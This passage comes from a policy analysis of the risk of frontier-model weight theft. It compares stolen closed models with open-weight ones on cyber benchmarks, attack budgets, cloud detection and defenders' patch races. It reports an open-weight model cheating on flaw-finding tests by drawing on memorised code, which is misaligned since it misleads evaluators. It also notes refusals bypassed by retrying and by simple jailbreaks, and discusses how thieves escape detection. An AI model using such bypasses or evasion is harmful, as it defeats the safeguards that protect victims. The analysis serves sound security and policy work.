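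The exception holds on cost. Ten long runs cost a few hundred dollars at full load. If each needed a hundred times as much inference, the total would be about $26,000 on rented hardware or $79,000 at Opus 5 prices. Either is a serious expense for an individual but not for a well-funded group. But if a thief can afford to run a few hard tasks, a customer usually can too. The cost of inference therefore offers little protection against a determined misuser, but this doesn't show that the misuser needs stolen weights. With extra inference, some models that anyone can download may also reach the required level.

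### States, criminal groups and individuals

According to security assessments, states are the attackers most likely to steal a leading lab's weights, and they are also the best able to use them. If a government set aside 1,600 GPUs in its own data centre to run a model of Kimi K3's size, it could make about 16,000 runs a day of 100 million tokens each, and 30,000 in under two days. A government might pay more per run this way to hide its targets from an American company.

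A criminal group has to earn back what it spends. The 16-GPU system would cost about $4,200 a day to rent, which the group could afford if one successful extortion brought in far more. But it would have cheaper options, such as stolen API keys and open-weight models, so stolen weights would be worth the trouble only if those failed.

An individual would probably get the weights only if someone else leaked them, as happened with Meta's model in 2023. With $1,000, they could then rent the 16 GPUs for under six hours, enough for about 39 long runs at full load. The same money would buy about 13 runs at Opus 5 prices, without the work of getting a very large model to run across many chips. Under these illustrative assumptions, an individual with no quota could still make only tens of long attempts rather than thousands.

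Whether a state's larger supply gives it a lasting advantage depends on its goal. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a well-funded user with one on a small fixed budget. Better chips and software help both, but only the first also spends more each year. Let P(C) be the performance that an amount of compute C buys. If the two users start with C₀ and their effective compute grows each year by factors b and a, with b larger than a, the gap after t years is:

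P(bᵗ × C₀) − P(aᵗ × C₀)

If performance has an upper limit, as the chance of success on one task does at 100%, both users approach it and the gap eventually closes. The gap can last or widen when measured by the number of targets an attacker can hit, which has no comparable limit.

The effect also appears with fixed budgets. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and a criminal group can make 3,000 attempts while a state can make 300,000. Against a single target, the group has a 95% chance of success and the state is almost certain to succeed, so a hundred times the hardware adds about 5 percentage points. If both spread their attempts over a very large number of similar targets, the group can expect three successes and the state 300. Fogelson and colleagues caution that gaps on measures with an upper limit can still grow for a long time before they close, and that being slightly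 ahead may be enough in a contest with defenders. A state's extra hardware could therefore help it exploit a flaw before the victim fixes it.

### What a cloud provider can notice

A thief who rents GPUs avoids the AI developer but still deals with a cloud provider, which could notice suspicious activity. The provider knows who opened the account, how they paid, how many chips they use and for how long. It can also measure how much data moves in and out. If the attacker launches an intrusion from the rented machines, the provider may see the traffic or hear from the victim.

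A cloud provider does not normally read its customers' prompts and answers, as an API provider can. Running a stolen model also looks ordinary from outside, because many businesses copy open-weight models of similar size onto rented GPUs and run agents on them all day. A sudden large rental by a new customer might justify an identity check, but that would not show which model the customer was running. If a developer discovered a theft, it could give cloud providers a digital fingerprint of the stolen files, but many customers would resist giving the access needed to check their data for a match.

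The chance of discovery therefore depends more on the rental than on the number of attempts. An API customer whose attempts each have a 0.1% chance of success and a 1% risk of a ban has a 9% chance of succeeding before being banned. Suppose a thief rents GPUs for long enough to make 2,995 attempts, with a 10% risk of discovery over the whole rental. The thief's chance of success is then at least 86%. The thief could double the number of attempts by renting twice as many chips for the same time, and the cloud provider would see only a larger order.

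If investigators trace an attack to a rented machine, the cloud provider's payment and login records may identify the renter even if nobody read the prompts. A criminal group or an individual has to accept that risk or buy hardware, which also leaves a trail. A state that runs the model in its own data centre doesn't face this risk.

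## How much does theft add to what open-weight models already allow?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can already run it without filters, quotas or monitoring, just as a thief can run a stolen model. Theft therefore adds only the difference in ability between the stolen model and the best open-weight one, when both run on the same hardware for the same number of attempts.

Refusals are a small obstacle on many open-weight models, even before anyone trains the models not to refuse. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that this Chinese model refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that involved writing exploits. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a cyber task, AISI got past the refusal by trying again a few times. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of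 Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues report that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which sells a competing product.

### How many months behind

AISI's July 2026 report on open-weight models compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models. On 70 narrow cyber tasks, with five attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The result was the same at every level of difficulty, and when AISI allowed 50 million tokens per task. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones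 by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

DeepSeek V4-Pro's results show how much the estimate depends on the test. It matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older, on the narrow tasks, but did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a frontier model for cyber work. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has few networks. It also cannot tell whether a model that stalled lacked hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan.

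Other estimates use broader tests or newer models. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on a range of subjects in April 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. Barry applies a version of that index to hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days until an open-weight model matches an earlier frontier score. The latest comparison of attacks on simulated networks is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

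| Source | Ability compared | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May | General | Best available since January | 4 on average |
| CAISI, July | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| CAISI, July | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| AISI, July | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, autumn | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
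| AISI, December | Simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 |

In December, AISI said the gap "has broadly held" since July. The estimates use different tests and models, so Raschka's low figure is not evidence of a sudden change. On the same scale, Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind, nearly twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

All these lags probably understate what a thief could gain, because they start from a closed model's release, and its developer had the finished weights before then. The developer may also hold stronger models than the one compared. AISI notes, for instance, that Claude Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model.

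The advantage is also temporary. With open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind, a thief who copied a model on its release day and took a month to get it running would have 3 to 6 months before others could download an equally good model. To stay ahead after that, the thief would have to steal a newer model.

### The gap on particular tasks

A lag in months is a poor measure of how much more a stolen model could do. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from two months earlier, differ very little on some tests and greatly on others.

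| Benchmark | What the model does | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| FrontierScience | Science olympiad problems | 74.5% | 83.0% |
| CTF Archive | Hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 65.6% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7% | 80.1% |
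| ExploitBench | Writing exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine | 21.4% | 57.2% |

On these figures, stealing Mythos Preview in the summer of 2026 would have helped a thief a lot with exploits but only a little with science questions. The first two tests may hide a real difference, though, because their questions are too easy to separate strong models.

ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Heelan's exploit experiment used a much smaller engine, so it didn't show whether models could exploit one as large as V8. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. The score is the share of 16 milestones it reaches across the flaws. The last milestone, arbitrary code execution, lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

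*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of every earlier open-weight model. But it did not reach the last milestone, code execution, on any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20. An attacker who needed code execution would therefore have gained far more from stealing one of those closed models in July than the scores suggest.

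The difference did not last. By September, Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, an ability they had first seen in Mythos Preview five months earlier. The security company Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios, each with several stages that depended on one another. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model completed three of the scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model.

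Some of GLM-5.3's apparent skill at finding flaws comes from memory. Irregular tested the model by planting flaws in open-source code and asking it to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training, sometimes for its first clue. Memory would help less with private software. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so the use of memory casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on the gap between open and closed models.

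An open-weight developer can also hold an ability back. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's skill at writing exploits before publishing the weights. A thief who steals a closed model gets whatever exploit-writing skill its developer left in. Even with this reduction, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's three new networks, which had stronger defences than earlier ones. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the first of these networks had live antivirus on every machine, and puts Kimi K3.1 Pro's cost at about $42 per successful run. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

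### Whether many weak attempts can replace a few strong ones

Someone with only an open-weight model might make up for its weakness by trying more often. Let p_s be the chance of success per attempt with the stolen model and p_o the chance with the open-weight one. If both get k attempts, theft raises the chance of at least one success by:

(1 − p_o)^k − (1 − p_s)^k

The table gives this increase, in percentage points, for two hypothetical tasks. On the first, the open-weight model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and the stolen model once in 100. On the second, the rates are one in 10 million and one in 10,000.

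| Attempts with each model | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 300 | 69 | 3 |
| 3,000 | 5 | 26 |
| 30,000 | 0 | 95 |

On the first task, theft helps most at a few hundred attempts. When both chances are small, the peak is at about:

k = ln(p_s / p_o) / (p_s − p_o)

which is 256 attempts here. Beyond that, the weaker model catches up, so unlimited sampling makes the theft worth less. On the second task the weaker model stays close to zero, and each increase in attempts makes the theft worth more. Whether volume can replace strength therefore depends on how often the open-weight model succeeds at all.

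The Last Ones is a real example of a task that Kimi K3 can solve with enough attempts. It succeeded in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven of ten. At those rates, a top closed model needs three or four attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, and Kimi K3 needs 29. At the earlier estimate of $26 per run on rented GPUs, 29 runs cost about $750, which a small criminal group could easily afford. However, one success in ten attempts is weak evidence of the true rate, which could be as low as 0.25%. At that rate, Kimi K3 would need about 1,200 runs, costing about $31,000.

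Weaker models are also often cheaper per attempt. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If the same prices applied to harder tasks, DeepSeek would cost less per success as long as its success rate per attempt was more than about 1/45 of Opus's. GLM-5.2 had a smaller price advantage over Opus 4.6, at $6.12 against $15.17.

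CAISI's method of ranking models suggests a rough exchange rate between strength and attempts. On its scale, a model 400 points ahead of another has ten times the odds of solving a task. Odds are p/(1 − p), which is almost the same as p when p is small. On a hard task, a model that trails by Δ points would therefore need more attempts by a factor of about:

10^(Δ/400)

That is ten times as many for a gap of 400 points and a hundred times as many for 800. But the calculation assumes the factor is the same for every task, which is the point in dispute. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, so the factor varies widely and sometimes favours the older model. Someone using several open-weight models could probably solve more tasks than they could with any one of them alone.

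### Tasks the weaker model never solves

The evidence that weaker models can't substitute for stronger ones comes from tasks where the weaker models have no recorded success. Kimi K3 failed to achieve code execution, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed to break into AISI's Zero Energy network, which both newer OpenAI models broke into reliably.

Neither result proves that more attempts would be useless. If Kimi K3 had a 7% average chance of code execution per attempt, it would still fail on all 41 flaws about one time in twenty. A thousand attempts per flaw would distinguish tasks where success is nearly impossible from tasks where it is rare, but neither institute tried that many.

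Longer attempts can widen the gap between models. AISI estimated the length of cyber task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. When the token limit rose from 2.5 million to 50 million, that length rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for one recent model, and from about 2 hours to 14 hours at the current frontier. Both lengths grew six- or sevenfold, so the stronger model's lead stayed similar in proportion but became much larger in hours. With 50 million tokens, a task that takes a person ten hours is within the stronger model's 80% range and well outside the weaker model's, though the weaker model might still succeed sometimes.

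Some runs also stop making progress long before they use up their tokens. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Restarting the run mostly repeats those eleven steps. An attacker could instead save the run's state at that point and retry only the step that fails, or give that step to another model or a person. Skilled groups can therefore get more from a weak model than these tests suggest, as long as the target doesn't change while they work on it.

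Open-weight models substitute best for stolen ones on short tasks that an attacker can check privately and automatically, such as hacking puzzles, exploits for small programs and searches for flaws in software the attacker can copy. Stolen weights also add little for criminals with many acceptable targets, because they can choose the ones an open-weight model can handle.

Making more attempts with a weaker model is a poor substitute for using a stronger one when defenders are watching. If each attempt carries a 5% risk of detection, the earlier formula gives a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt at most a 17% chance overall, and a model with a 10% chance per attempt at most 67%. Extra attempts also don't help when there is no way to identify the right answer. In such cases theft keeps its full value, if the stolen model is better at the task.

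For biology, the available tests do not establish how much theft would add. GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI tested, and in more detail, but CAISI did not grade the answers for accuracy. AISI warns that its estimates of how far open-weight models lag cover only cyber skills. A stronger model could give a scientist better advice for each experiment, and extra suggestions from a weaker model would not replace that, but those estimates don't measure how much better the advice would be.

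### What holds offenders back

Open-weight models have no quotas, so if quotas were the main obstacle for criminals, they could have switched to these models and run them privately. Yet Anthropic's cases from December 2025 to August 2026 include people who stole API keys, bought access from resellers and opened fraudulent accounts to use Claude. Convenience explains part of this, because a stolen key costs its user nothing and needs no servers. Claude's quality probably explains the rest. One criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in the hope of reaching an unreleased Claude model, which is the clearest sign that some offenders want a more capable model than they can get.

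Volume was rarely the problem in these cases. Account bans and regional restrictions caused offenders more visible trouble than quotas did.

This evidence is biased because Anthropic sees only people who use Claude. If 90 of 100 criminal groups had switched to private models, Anthropic's reports would describe some of the other ten, and every group in them would appear to prefer hosted models. A private model leaves evidence on the attacker's own machines, which investigators seldom see. From the victim's systems, investigators may be unable to tell which model planned an intrusion, or whether a model was involved at all. Threat reports can therefore show that some offenders still want hosted models, but they provide almost no evidence of how many do not.

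A third possibility is that neither quotas nor the strength of the best model matters much to ordinary crime. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task limits most of the criminal economy, which includes access brokers, payment channels and weapons markets. In this view, the larger change comes from cheap private agents that help at every stage and let one person supervise several break-ins at once, and an open-weight model at the level of GLM-5.2 would already be enough to run them.

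This is a forecast, and there is little direct evidence of criminals working that way on private hardware. But it is consistent with the arithmetic for offenders with many targets, and it implies that the theft of a frontier model would change ordinary crime less than the next open-weight release would. The offenders who would gain most from a stolen model are those who need to attack a particular well-defended target. These are mainly states, which also have the best chance of stealing one.

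### Testing with a thief's budget

A safety test meant to cover theft needs a budget as large as a thief could afford. The 16-GPU system described earlier could complete about 4,900 runs of 100 million tokens each in a month, for around $125,000 in rent. AISI's network tests usually allow ten runs. If a model fails all ten, its chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. A thief with 4,900 runs would probably succeed at least once even if that chance were only 0.06%, so ten failures are very weak evidence that this thief would fail.

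A developer can narrow that range without making thousands of full runs. Suppose an attack has four stages and the model has a 10% chance of getting through each. A complete attempt succeeds about once in 10,000 tries, so ten full runs would almost certainly find nothing. If testers instead make 50 attempts at each stage, starting the model at that stage, they can expect about five successes per stage. From those results they can estimate the chance of success for a complete run, and for an attacker who saves progress and repeats only the failed stage. These estimates will be wrong if an early mistake makes a later stage harder, because each test starts from a clean position.

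A score at one token budget doesn't show whether the model was still improving, so AISI recommends reporting a curve of scores across budgets. AISI says it now tests models at several budgets and is developing a way to find the smallest informative one, by checking whether the model has stopped progressing to harder tasks. Using more than 100 million tokens can still help. In an Epoch AI benchmark that AISI cites, where models rebuild existing programs, one recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not.

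For a decision about theft, the graph should also show the best open-weight model at the same budgets. The gap between the two curves is what a thief would gain. The model that might be stolen should be tested with its trained refusals removed, because a thief would remove them. In its capability tests, CAISI switched off the filters around the American models but left their trained refusals in place.

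Such tests are more important because most of the protections that OpenAI describes for Astra work only on OpenAI's own systems, and Anthropic's August risk report excludes the most capable insiders and state attackers. A safety framework that approves a release because the API is well guarded does not cover theft by these attackers. It could do so by stating what the model can do without safeguards on a state's budget, and by setting the required level of weight security accordingly. That requirement could be relaxed for an old model once an open-weight model matches it.

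### Searching first

Defenders can use the same models and the same volume to look for flaws in their own software. Suppose each attempt has a chance p of finding a particular flaw. If defenders make m attempts and fix whatever they find before an attacker makes k attempts, the chance that the attacker ends up with a usable flaw is:

(1 − p)^m × [1 − (1 − p)^k]

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of finding a flaw, and the attacker and defenders each make 3,000 attempts, the attacker has a 4.7% chance of finding the flaw when the defenders have missed it. Ten times as many attempts would raise the attacker's chance only to 5%, because the defenders have usually found the flaw already. If each attempt has a 0.01% chance, the same increase takes the attacker from 19% to 70%. Defenders would also have to make 30,000 attempts to bring that below 5%. The ability to make many private attempts is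 therefore most dangerous for flaws that defenders have searched for only lightly.

Keeping the best models closed for a time lets defenders use them before attackers can. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Five months later, anyone could download a model with similar abilities. Theft would shorten that period. If defenders fixed 20% of the remaining flaws each month, about a third would be left after five months. An attacker who stole the model at the start could exploit all the flaws, about three times as many as one who waited for the open model.

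Finding a flaw is also quicker than fixing it everywhere. In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, issued emergency patches for two critical flaws that researchers had found with OpenAI and Google models. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how word of the flaws leaked early and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Within five days of the patches, attackers had compromised a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK knew of no mass exploitation. Although defenders had found the flaws first, every site that had not installed the patch was still exposed.

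A published patch can also help an attacker, because it shows where the flaw was. ExploitBench tests this situation by giving the model both the vulnerable program and the fix. In July, the best closed models succeeded at this task about half the time, while the best open-weight model never did. A thief with a closed model could have turned public patches into working exploits while organisations were still installing the patches. Only the hardware and the days left before the targets updated would have limited the number of attempts.
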